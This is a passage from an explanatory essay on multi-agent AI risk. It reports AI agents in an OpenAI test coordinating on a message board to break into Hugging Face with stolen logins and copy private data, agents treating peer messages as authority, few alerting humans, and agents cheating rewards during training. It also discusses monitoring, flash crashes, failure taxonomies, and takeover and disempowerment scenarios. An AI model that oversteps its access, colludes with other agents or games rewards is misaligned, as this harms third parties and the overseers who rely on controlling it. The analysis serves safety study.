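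Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down, but they do not know why. The remaining agents carried on until 13 July, when Hugging Face locked them out. Some of them then reported on the board that their logins had stopped working.

### Refusals, a veto and silence

Agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Greenblatt's team found strong evidence that agents knew the attack lay outside their task, and no case of an agent concluding that OpenAI wanted it. A few agents refused, including one that read the board, called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't". OpenAI reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent kept using stolen logins but decided against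 shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines.

In the clearest case of restraint, an agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset, a person outside the test, to ask for access. It worried that this would be manipulative and asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first agent dropped the idea. The veto was signed 38148C, so it may have come from the same agent that had posted the stolen logins shortly before.

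A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only 3 to 6 agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did. One reasoned that reporting exposed logins was not its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone, though they did not look for one. Some agents raised their concerns with the board instead. The board could sometimes restrain an agent, as the email veto shows, but over 90% of the agents on it at the time still joined the attack.

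### How reliable the evidence is

Greenblatt and the METR investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators could not read them all and relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages of reports and made errors that took some time to catch, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft graph. They also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an attacker's action was malicious and deceptive.

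The investigators found no case of an analysis agent lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed one. They also warn that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. Such exaggeration would matter most in accounts of individual agents, such as the volunteers, because the investigators could not always read enough of a transcript to confirm what happened.

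The count of messages is more reliable than the figure of 700 attackers. The investigators sorted the messages with ordinary text searches, and they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose transcript they had. The number of attackers is less certain because an AI model decided which agents had taken part. Hugging Face, the victim, also provided evidence for the broad course of the attack, which it reconstructed from more than 17,000 logged events before it knew who was responsible. However, it too used an AI model for the analysis.

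OpenAI also influenced what the investigators could find by setting the dates that the inquiry covered and supplying the data. It could redact confidential details, and the investigators could not run the main model themselves. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They stand by their conclusions, but say they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident.

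### Was any agent in control?

The message board easily passes the removal test for distributed agency. Agents started boards in May, in June and at least twice on 8 July, so without this board's founder they would probably have gathered on another one. A later experiment in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) supports this, since a single configuration line listing a shared message board was enough to get agents to coordinate on it. However, no rule in that experiment forbade messages, and the agents shared no login keys, so agents that talk to each other may not automatically go on to share stolen access.

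Roles also passed from agent to agent. The founder handed its research to the organiser, and other agents led the attack. When the owner of a shared file went silent, a teammate announced a countdown to give others time to veto a replacement, then replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

Agents could also gain authority over other agents by posting messages. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not allow this. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. No human had given either agent authority over Hugging Face. In Vaid's controlled experiments, by contrast, agents copied a cheat they had seen without being told to repeat it.

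The case for central control rests on the coordinators. The organiser issued roughly 20% of assignments on 9 July, but its share fell to about 5% by 11 July, when the attack began in earnest. It hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own task, and appeared to lose interest when the agents it sent found no connection. JAN183411 had more influence over the attack. When it asked the "swarm" to hold, other agents reasoned that they should wait for its signal.

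Activity fell sharply after the mass stoppage on 12 July, but this does not show that the remaining agents depended on the attack's coordinators. All eleven agents that the investigators' AI model ranked as the most important coordinators were gone by early that morning, but most of the other agents on the board stopped at the same moment. The attack had also turned up little about the grader, which is another possible reason for the fall.

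According to OpenAI's timeline, the remaining agents collected more Hugging Face passwords on the afternoon of 12 July and copied private code early on 13 July. By then another agent had become an important coordinator. The attack could therefore continue for at least a day without its leading agents, although Hugging Face's defences were already partly breached. No one can say whether the attack would have begun without 38148c, which found the logins and made the first breach.

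About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one experimental model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Correcting the experimental model would probably have prevented an attack on this scale. It might not have prevented every break-in, because a GPT-5.6 Sol agent also ran code on a Hugging Face server after another agent had shown that it was possible. On 19 July, agents running on a third OpenAI model regained administrator access to the package store using material that earlier agents had left there. This continuation across models resembles what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, but OpenAI developed all three models.

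OpenAI could also have stopped the incident. It launched every agent and owned the store where they met, and its staff could have ended the tests on 27 June. Control was distributed among the agents, but unlike in the bank run, one company could have prevented the harm. The incident therefore falls short of fully distributed agency under the strict removal test, which counts people and organisations as participants. It is closer to a single-actor threat than the number of agents suggests, although OpenAI did not intend the attack and was unaware of it.

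Some of the attackers' actions were harmful even when considered individually. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the incident, divides it into four steps, beginning with test files in shared infrastructure and a request for help, and notes that some of the behaviours were not egregious in themselves. That is fair for the early steps, but an agent that knowingly uses a stolen login has misbehaved whatever the others do, and testing that agent alone could in principle have revealed the problem.

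### Two readings of the agents' behaviour

OpenAI's explanation starts with the models' training, during which some agents earned rewards by cheating. One copied the reference program that its task told it to recreate. The rate of complex cheating rose over a training run that contributed to the experimental model. The models also rarely gave up on a task, and as they worked longer on tasks that looked impossible, some tried riskier methods.

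OpenAI believes that the agents communicated without authorisation because its models generalised from the permitted kind of teamwork to the forbidden kind. It trains its leading models to hand work to a few sub-agents through an official messaging tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found other channels during training, and the training rewarded the result. Over the same training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This fits OpenAI's explanation but does not prove it. A comparison with a model trained without the tool would be a better test.

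OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. After the incident, it found that models were up to 100 or more times less likely to break into outside systems during ExploitGym tasks when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. It calculates that its current monitoring, in which AI models read agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it made this calculation after learning what to look for, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Staff had already seen a message board in June and let the test continue.

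Michael Morris, who studies how human groups form norms, argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026) that the agents behaved as a tribe and that calling them a swarm misses what was new. Members of a swarm, such as a column of ants, react to their neighbours, while members of a tribe also copy one another's customs, make sacrifices for the group and maintain institutions that outlast individuals. Morris points to the HOLD and VETO commands, the volunteers that risked their own scores and the signatures that protected against impostors.

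These behaviours are real, and the handover from the founder to the organiser fits a tribe better than a swarm. But human tribes build up their customs over generations, whereas these agents probably brought many of theirs from training, which included a great deal of human writing about teams. Greenblatt's team noticed that agents often understood cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because similar models were working on similar tasks. Such understanding would let conventions spread quickly without much of a culture. The institutions were also limited. The signatures appeared only on the last day of the investigated period, and only 429 messages carried one.

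The two readings are compatible, since OpenAI mainly explains why the agents cheated and communicated, and Morris describes how they organised themselves. If the problem lies in training, a developer should check each model for cheating and unauthorised messages. If groups of agents can develop customs that hold them together, the developer also needs to watch what a group comes to treat as normal, even if no agent brought the custom to the group. Agents that rediscovered the board after 13 July adopted the signatures that earlier agents had left behind, which is some evidence for the second concern.

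### OpenAI's immediate response

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, after a security alert about unusual activity around the package store. It blocked the test completely the next day and later removed the store from its research sandboxes. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the experimental model. It also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

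OpenAI is also using new training exercises. Some reward agents that identify a broken task and stop or ask for help, and others teach agents to distrust instructions from sources without authority. Teaching this distrust is harder, because OpenAI still wants its agents to accept work from one another when a user has asked them to cooperate.

OpenAI now requires AI monitors to read the reasoning of its more capable models whenever those models use tools in training or tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The on-call staff had no such rule on 27 June and left the agents running.

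## Miscoordination and runaway feedback

Some harms come from agents that all follow their own rules and gain nothing from the result, so a monitor that looks for rule-breaking, such as the use of a stolen login, can miss them. In the spring of 2011, for example, two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, while used copies started at $35.54.

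In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen explains how he tracked the two prices and found the cause, a loop between two pricing programs. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price slightly below that of its rival, bordeebook, at 0.9983 times bordeebook's price. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Since $0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.2684$, both prices rose by about 27% a day. The table starts on the day bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57.

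| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $2.78 million | $3.54 million |
| 1 | $3.53 million | $4.49 million |
| 2 | $4.48 million | $5.69 million |
| 3 | $5.68 million | $7.22 million |
| 8 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

The calculated price after eight rounds is within $50 of the book's peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97.

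Either rule works well enough against a rival with a steady price. If the rival always charged $100, profnath would charge $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06, and those prices would not change. Eisen suspects that bordeebook did not own the book and needed the margin because it planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one. Sellers who collude profit from the prices they set, but neither of these two was likely to find a buyer.

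### When a loop grows

If one seller charges $a$ times its rival's price and the rival charges $b$ times the first seller's, a starting price $p_0$ becomes, after $n$ rounds,

$$p_n = (ab)^n p_0$$

The price grows without limit if $ab$ is greater than 1 and shrinks towards zero if $ab$ is less than 1, the same threshold as for the reproduction number. Two sellers that each undercut the other by 1% have $ab \approx 0.98$, so their prices fall by about 2% a round until one reaches its lowest acceptable price.

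Exponential growth can go unnoticed for a long time. If the price of a $100 book rises 27% a day, it takes about 52 days to reach $23.7 million, but it stays below $600 for about the first week.

A small adjustment to either seller's percentage would not have stopped the spiral. To bring $ab$ below 1, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21%, or bordeebook would have had to reduce its markup to less than 0.2%. A price ceiling would have been simpler. If bordeebook had refused to charge more than $200, profnath would have settled at $199.66. Either seller could have prevented the outcome, though neither intended or controlled it, as with the two support payments that together broke a company's cap.

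Most agents don't multiply a rival's price by a fixed number, but the condition still applies if $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly each side responds to a small change. Suppose a $1 fall in a share price prompts sales that push it down another 60 cents. That fall causes another of 36 cents, and so on, for a total of $2.50. If the first response were $1.10 instead, each fall would be bigger than the last, and the price would keep dropping until somebody behaved differently.

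### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Something like this happened to the US stock market on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote that account at length in *The Flash Crash*, and their own early analysis was one of the account's sources.

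At 2:32 p.m., when the market was already volatile, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen by 5.1%. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then halted E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilised and began to climb.

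The fund's program created a feedback loop because its speed depended on trading volume and its own sales added to that volume. It set its sales at 9% of volume, so it would have sped itself up if each contract it sold led other traders to exchange more than about 11 contracts among themselves ($0.09 \times 11 \approx 1$). This is a simplification, since volume also rises for other reasons. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day. At the earlier volume, the program would have needed between three and four hours to sell 75,000 contracts. During the crash, it sold almost half of them in 13 minutes.

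Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When only a few contracts remain on offer at the best price, these traders tend to take them just before the price moves. This does little harm in a calm market, where it speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds, but during the crash it used up the remaining buy orders faster. Prices became more volatile as a result, and the volatility made the traders act faster still.

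Individual shares fared worse than the index. Many small investors had standing orders to sell if a share fell to a certain price, so falling prices set off more sales. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, blamed such prices on "stub" quotes, placeholder orders at a penny or so that nobody expects to be filled, and called for abolishing them.

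### The dispute over the cause

In April 2015, the CFTC charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working in London, with manipulating E-mini prices and so contributing to the conditions behind the crash (CFTC, 2015). Sarao placed large sell orders that he did not intend to trade, a practice called spoofing, to make other traders think many people wanted to sell. He later admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including 6 May. A court ordered him to pay more than $38 million (CFTC, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*, 2016).

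That admission concerns the imbalance, not whether it caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every order in the E-mini market, millisecond by millisecond. The imbalance was real, but it consisted of orders far from the current price, which had little or no effect on later prices. They conclude that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao, and that the regulators' original explanation fits the data. They can't rule out that some trading programs monitored distant orders, because the programs' designs are secret.

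Aldrich and colleagues also compared the May 2010 crash with 9 August 2011, when the exchange had its heaviest message traffic up to that time. Both were tense days, and E-mini prices moved in much the same way during the same afternoon hour, apart from the sudden plunge and recovery in 2010. So heavy automated trading is not enough to cause a crash. They suggest that the market in 2010 may have been near a critical point, where any of millions of ordinary actions could have set off the fall.

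*The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) presents suggestive evidence for another explanation, that the traders who normally keep prices in line across exchanges stopped doing so, which left the fund to rely on the buyers in a single market. The three papers emphasise different causes, but their explanations are partly compatible, and none requires a participant that wanted a crash.

### What trading halts can do

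The recovery after the five-second halt is encouraging. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate on the exchange's behalf that trading resumed at 1056.75 points and the price reached 1097 within three minutes. CME Group credits the pause with giving traders time to place new buy orders. In terms of the growth condition, a halt briefly sets every response to zero, so the feedback loop has to start again from new orders.

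The exchange has an interest in that explanation, and the timing is also consistent with another. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some share trades were increasingly delayed during the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labelling those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. The halt may also have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

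Halting trading in one market doesn't protect the others. More than three minutes after E-mini trading had resumed, Accenture's shares fell to one cent. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, in which traders submit their orders together instead of racing one another.

Amazon could have used a similar brake. A rule that froze any listing whose price doubled within a week would have caught the book in three days. Halts are harder to apply to a bank run by AI assistants. The bank could suspend transfers, but the news might lead assistants to withdraw money from other banks. A halt also can't help much when prices are falling for a good reason, because the agents will resume selling as soon as they can.

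The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also said a trading model might learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely. Trading halts would slow a collective sell-off, but a model that had learned to profit from turmoil might learn to profit from the halts too.

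### How teams of language-model agents fail

Miscoordination inside a company's own team of agents is less dramatic but much more common. In 2025 Cemri and colleagues published a catalogue of such failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They studied traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did, and counted a run as a failure if the team did not achieve its task. Three people independently labelled 15 traces and agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then labelled a larger set. The collection now holds 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

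The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups. Faults in the system's design, such as agents that repeat a finished step or don't stop when they should, account for a little over 40% of failures. About a third come from "inter-agent misalignment", which here means agents working at cross purposes, as when one ignores another's input. The rest, a little over a fifth, are failures to check the result properly.

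These percentages are shares of the failures found, so a company can't use them to estimate how often its team of agents will fail. Several of the failure modes, including repeated steps, could also affect an agent working alone. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model assigned most of the labels. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that AI judges given the same final answer and definitions could disagree about why a run had failed.

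*MAESTRO* found that failed runs often finish without any error message, so a manager may receive a wrong report that looks like a correct one. The kind of failure depends on the underlying model, so changing models may replace one problem with another.

How the agents are organised also affects how they fail. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which teams had to estimate a probability. In a team that worked in sequence, the later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In a team whose members criticised one another's answers, one agent gave up a minority view that was correct. A third team, told to reach agreement, settled near the midpoint of its members' estimates. Only the first two cases fit MAST's categories well. The paper suggests that designers could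 predict the likely kind of failure from a team's structure alone, which would be useful if it holds beyond a handful of cases.

Whether these failures will become rarer as models improve is largely an open question, but some evidence suggests they will. In Wang and Mannby's tests, replacing a weak sub-agent with a strong one eliminated the errors, and OpenAI's 10,000 mathematical agents evidently coordinated well enough to solve a famous problem. A capable pricing agent would presumably also notice that a book about flies should not cost $23 million. I expect less improvement where each agent's response is sensible, as in a bank run, because an agent that understands the run still has a reason to withdraw its money.

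### How a guess becomes a premise

Many failures in teams of agents begin with a small mistake that goes unquestioned. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives an invented example about a manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units at premium prices, the planning agent moves workers from other products, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses across three states. These three agents do their jobs correctly, given the number they received.

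The number also becomes more believable as agents pass it on. If the forecasting agent notes that the chart was hard to read but the purchasing agent leaves that out, the planning agent sees only the figure and a matching order for materials, which looks like independent confirmation. Reid and colleagues describe how a group can become steadily more confident in a claim even though no member was confident in it at first. They argue that language-model agents typically accept another agent's output as a "valid premise". A person in the purchasing department might instead have asked why demand had suddenly risen tenfold.

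Long chains make this worse. If each handoff has a 2% chance of introducing an error and nobody checks, the chance of at least one error in ten handoffs is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

A check that catches four errors out of five at each handoff reduces this to about 4%, provided the checker doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the agent it is checking. The checker also has to look at the original source, because an agent that reads only the forecast would find nothing wrong with 105,000.

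Some errors pass every check of this kind because no agent has said anything false. In another invented case from Reid and colleagues, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean it has been repaired and tells residents to use electricity normally. Thousands of appliances come on at once and overload the substation, causing a worse blackout.

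### When such failures could become catastrophic

The blackout example has the features that would make miscoordination most dangerous. The agents act faster than a person can step in, each action immediately affects the next (engineers call this tight coupling), and people can't easily do without the system. Speed alone can defeat human oversight. On 6 May 2010, the E-mini price fell by 5% and mostly recovered in less than 30 minutes, which is how long OpenAI's staff now have to assess a severe alert.

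Loose coupling gives people time to act. The booksellers updated their prices once a day and sold nothing, so the loop could run for weeks without hurting anyone. If a program had also been buying at those prices, the first sale could have ruined one of the firms.

The seriousness of a failure also depends on whether the harm can be undone. Exchanges can cancel obviously mistaken trades, and Kirilenko and colleagues think flash crashes probably do little damage to the market's ability to direct money where it is useful. The harm from a blackout in a hospital can't be reversed in the same way. Reid and colleagues expect banks, energy providers and healthcare networks to deploy large teams of agents. They warn that having a single owner does not remove the risk, and that the owner may increase it by choosing one model for every task.

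There is very little direct evidence of a catastrophe of this kind. In July 2025 Reid and colleagues acknowledged that there was little data on real failures of agent systems, partly because companies have reason to keep them quiet. The attack on Hugging Face a year later was a serious public failure, but the agents knowingly broke into another company's servers, so it is weak evidence about well-behaved agents. The flash crash is the best-documented case of fast automated feedback, but it happened in a market with an automatic brake, and prices recovered the same afternoon. The argument that agents could do the same to a power grid relies on the mechanism being similar. I find it plausible enough to justify installing automatic brakes first, but not enough to put a probability on the disaster.

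## Competition that pushes well-behaved agents towards harm

An automatic brake can stop a failure that unfolds in minutes. Competition between agents can do its harm over years, with no sudden event to trigger a brake. Customers move from careful agents to less careful ones that get better results, and no agent has to disobey its principal or even change its behaviour. (Tacit collusion is the opposite failure, because there the sellers compete too little.)

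*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates the problem with 100 fishing boats. When a radio warning reports whales nearby, 90 boats turn back, and the other 10 keep going and return with a catch. The captains who turned back earn nothing that day, so fewer of them may turn back next time. Bariach and Law expect AI agents to face similar choices in places without fines or reputations, where agents that ignore warnings could outcompete well-aligned ones.

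### How restraint loses ground

Suppose AI agents sell used cars for their owners. Careful agents, which volunteer every fault they know about, handle 90% of sales. Less restrained agents, which only answer the questions buyers ask, handle the other 10%. Both kinds serve the sellers, but the less restrained agents get better prices and so attract more business. In each round, their sales grow by 5% relative to those of the careful agents. If $x_n$ is their share of the market after $n$ rounds, then

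$$\frac{x_n}{1-x_n} = 1.05^n \times \frac{x_0}{1-x_0}$$

The ratio starts at 10 to 90, or 1/9, and the less restrained agents hold half the market when it reaches 1. That takes

$$n = \frac{\ln 9}{\ln 1.05} \approx 45$$

rounds, or a little under four years if a round is a month. After another 45 rounds they hold 90%.

This calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant, that nobody enforces any rules and that no agent imitates another. The result depends heavily on all three assumptions.

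| Change to the example | Rounds until the less restrained agents hold half the market |
|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| Their advantage is 1% a round instead of 5% | 221 |
| Penalties cost them 5% of their sales each round | Never |
| Developers also loosen 2% of the remaining careful agents each round | 17 |

With the penalty, the ratio is multiplied by $1.05 \times 0.95 = 0.9975$ each round, so it slowly shrinks. Enforcement can work without catching every offender, as long as offenders lose slightly more from it than they gain. The advantage might also fade without any enforcement, as buyers who got faulty cars learn to ask more questions or to pay extra for an agent they trust.

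Bariach and Law argue that norms, reputation and law give people reasons for restraint, and that agents do not yet have this "social fabric". The second claim is too strong for agents whose principals are easy to find, since consumer law still applies to a car seller and a marketplace can ban a dishonest account. It is more convincing for agents that trade mostly with other agents, across borders, on behalf of principals nobody can identify.

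### Critch's production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) makes a similar argument about the whole economy. Critch's example of a robust agent-agnostic process is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because the group keeps going if one person wanders off, and the straggler catches up, and it is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to leave the group.

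The dangerous version is a story about a "production web" of automated companies:

1. Several technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind.
2. The most automated companies make deals faster, so they begin to trade mainly with one another. One of them develops software that can also do engineering, and within a few years software and robots replace almost all the workers.
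3. Goods become cheap and plentiful. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and it is hard to prove harm in court while customers appear to benefit. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people.
4. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies and can't shut them down.
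5. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract companies, and stricter countries follow or lose importance. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure acts as a control loop, as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature after somebody opens a window. If one company keeps its human managers, a faster rival takes its customers. If a court shuts down the leading company, the next one fills the gap, as new message boards replaced old ones among OpenAI's agents in 2026.

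Correcting one company or one AI system therefore changes little. Critch recommends giving every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside, and reducing the competitive pressure, for example through agreements between companies. The story assumes that markets reliably reward efficiency. A commenter on the post pointed out that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can rebel.

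### What Christiano and Critch disagree about

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, raised a more basic objection in the comments on Critch's post. He asked why the companies would stop serving their shareholders. A company run by truly aligned AI would automate just as fully and trade just as fast, but it would use the proceeds for its owners. If oxygen were running short, its AI chief executive would have warned the board long before and would try to secure some. On this view, Critch's scenario could happen only if there were also an ordinary alignment failure.

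Critch replied by describing how a company's board might gradually lose control of its AI chief executive. At first the board meets the AI regularly to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival boards are doing the same. Each board wishes they would all stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and each such concession reduces it a little.

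Christiano counts it as a central example of misalignment when an AI system keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants. His dispute with Critch is therefore partly about what "misalignment" means, since both accept that the companies in the story fail their owners. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, commented that the story would stop being plausible if people fixed either the alignment failure or the coordination failure, and Critch agreed.

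Christiano and Critch mainly disagree about how much a company loses by staying answerable to people. Christiano thinks the loss is tiny unless alignment proves hard. He imagines an investor who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%. He estimates that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the investor's share has fallen by only about half. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third.) Critch expects a large loss by default, because companies and countries have to agree on limits before any of them can slow down without losing too much. In the used-car example, the advantage per round would be a small fraction of 1% on Christiano's view, and big enough to matter within years on Critch's.

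They therefore give researchers different advice. Christiano favours work on aligning individual systems. Critch would send additional researchers to work on bargaining and cooperation, since technology companies already have commercial reasons to make their systems do what the companies want.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, sided with Christiano. He argued that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and that aligned AI advisers would tell their leaders that an unchecked race would kill them too. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between cultures would end in human extinction this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. These were personal estimates, and nobody has yet measured how much supervision puts a company at a disadvantage, which the argument depends on. Christiano's objection succeeds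 against the last steps of the story, where Critch never explains why companies that obey their owners would let those owners suffocate. It is weaker against the idea that owners might knowingly give up supervision to keep pace with rivals.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a fuller account of how people might lose influence without a sudden takeover. Societies serve their members partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. But economies, cultures and states also depend on human labour and thought, so they need people to be alive and fairly content. AI that replaces that labour and thought could weaken both kinds of influence.

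Workers influence the economy by spending their wages and by being able to strike. If AI does nearly all the work, most people lose both kinds of influence. AI systems might also decide more and more of what companies buy and build, so that production gradually stops following human demand.

Until now, groups whose beliefs made their members unproductive or killed them have tended to disappear, along with those beliefs. If AI systems produce most news, entertainment and conversation, a belief that harms people can keep spreading whatever happens to the people who hold it.

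States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies and its security from machines has less to fear from angry citizens. Politicians might still pass laws, but AI systems could draft, advise on and apply them. Officials might come to regard human decisions as slow or as a security risk.

Each of these changes can speed up the others. In a country where automated companies earn most of the income, for example, those companies could pay for lobbying and for media that praise automation. Voters who come to see automation as progress might then accept looser rules, which would allow the companies to replace more workers. The government would hesitate to restrain the companies because it would rely on them for tax revenue. Normally, voters can correct an economy that has stopped serving them, and public opinion can correct a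 government. That is much harder when people are losing influence over the economy, the government and public opinion at once, and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent.

### Criticism and replies

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. In his view, people would still own capital after their wages disappeared, and aligned AI could invest it for them. Competition might push the earnings of AI systems down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. As long as people had the money, they would decide which culture sold. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. Davidson guesses that everyone being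 disempowered despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as catastrophic misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

Kulveit replied that the argument requires only AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, not badly misaligned AI. Ownership and taxation depend on a state that enforces them, so people without wages would rely on the state more than they do now. A co-author added that someone who loses their savings today can still work. Kulveit also argued that culture shapes what consumers want, so having money does not protect them from its influence.

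Kulveit pointed to Britain's tax authority, which collects money in the King's name although the King has almost no say in how the government uses it. AI systems that serve an institution might similarly leave its nominal leaders with little real power. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their powers through civil war, revolution and the threat of more violence, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss.

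The co-author also complained that Davidson had examined the economy, culture and the state separately, when the argument is about how they interact. Davidson answered that because all three start out serving people, they could just as well reinforce one another in keeping people in charge. This is a strong point, because a feedback loop amplifies whatever direction it starts in, so Kulveit and colleagues need to explain the first push away from people. Competition is the most likely cause, and Davidson accepted that it could shift culture towards handing power to AI even while people were still rich. When he tried to make the strongest case for people losing power even with alignment solved, he found it more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. In that scenario, companies sell AI that flatters its users because it outsells AI that tells them unwelcome truths.

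Davidson also thinks people could respond to a gradual problem as it emerged, with help from AI. That assumes they would recognise the problem and agree on what to do. The co-author doubted that elites would cooperate, partly because they would have to agree on how to divide the gains and partly because some would let AI take over eventually in return for a century of wealth and power.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism, which is that Kulveit and colleagues, like similar accounts, assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. But mass unemployment could provoke strikes, unrest or strict new laws long before people had lost the power to act. That would interrupt this process, though not necessarily peacefully.

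### Experiments with a shared lake

Researchers can use simulations to study how agents behave when restraint means getting less. The overfished lake that Hammond and colleagues use as an example of conflict comes from GovSim, a simulation described in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the lake collapses if fewer than five tons remain. The agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely, but if each takes 11, they empty the lake in the fourth month.

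Two other scenarios used the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river. Across all three, the resource lasted the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs with GPT-4o, 46.7% with Claude 3 Opus and 40% with GPT-4-turbo. With most of the other models, it never lasted that long. When a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell to 33.3% and the average catch per agent nearly halved, but in some runs the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. Communication reduced overuse by 21%.

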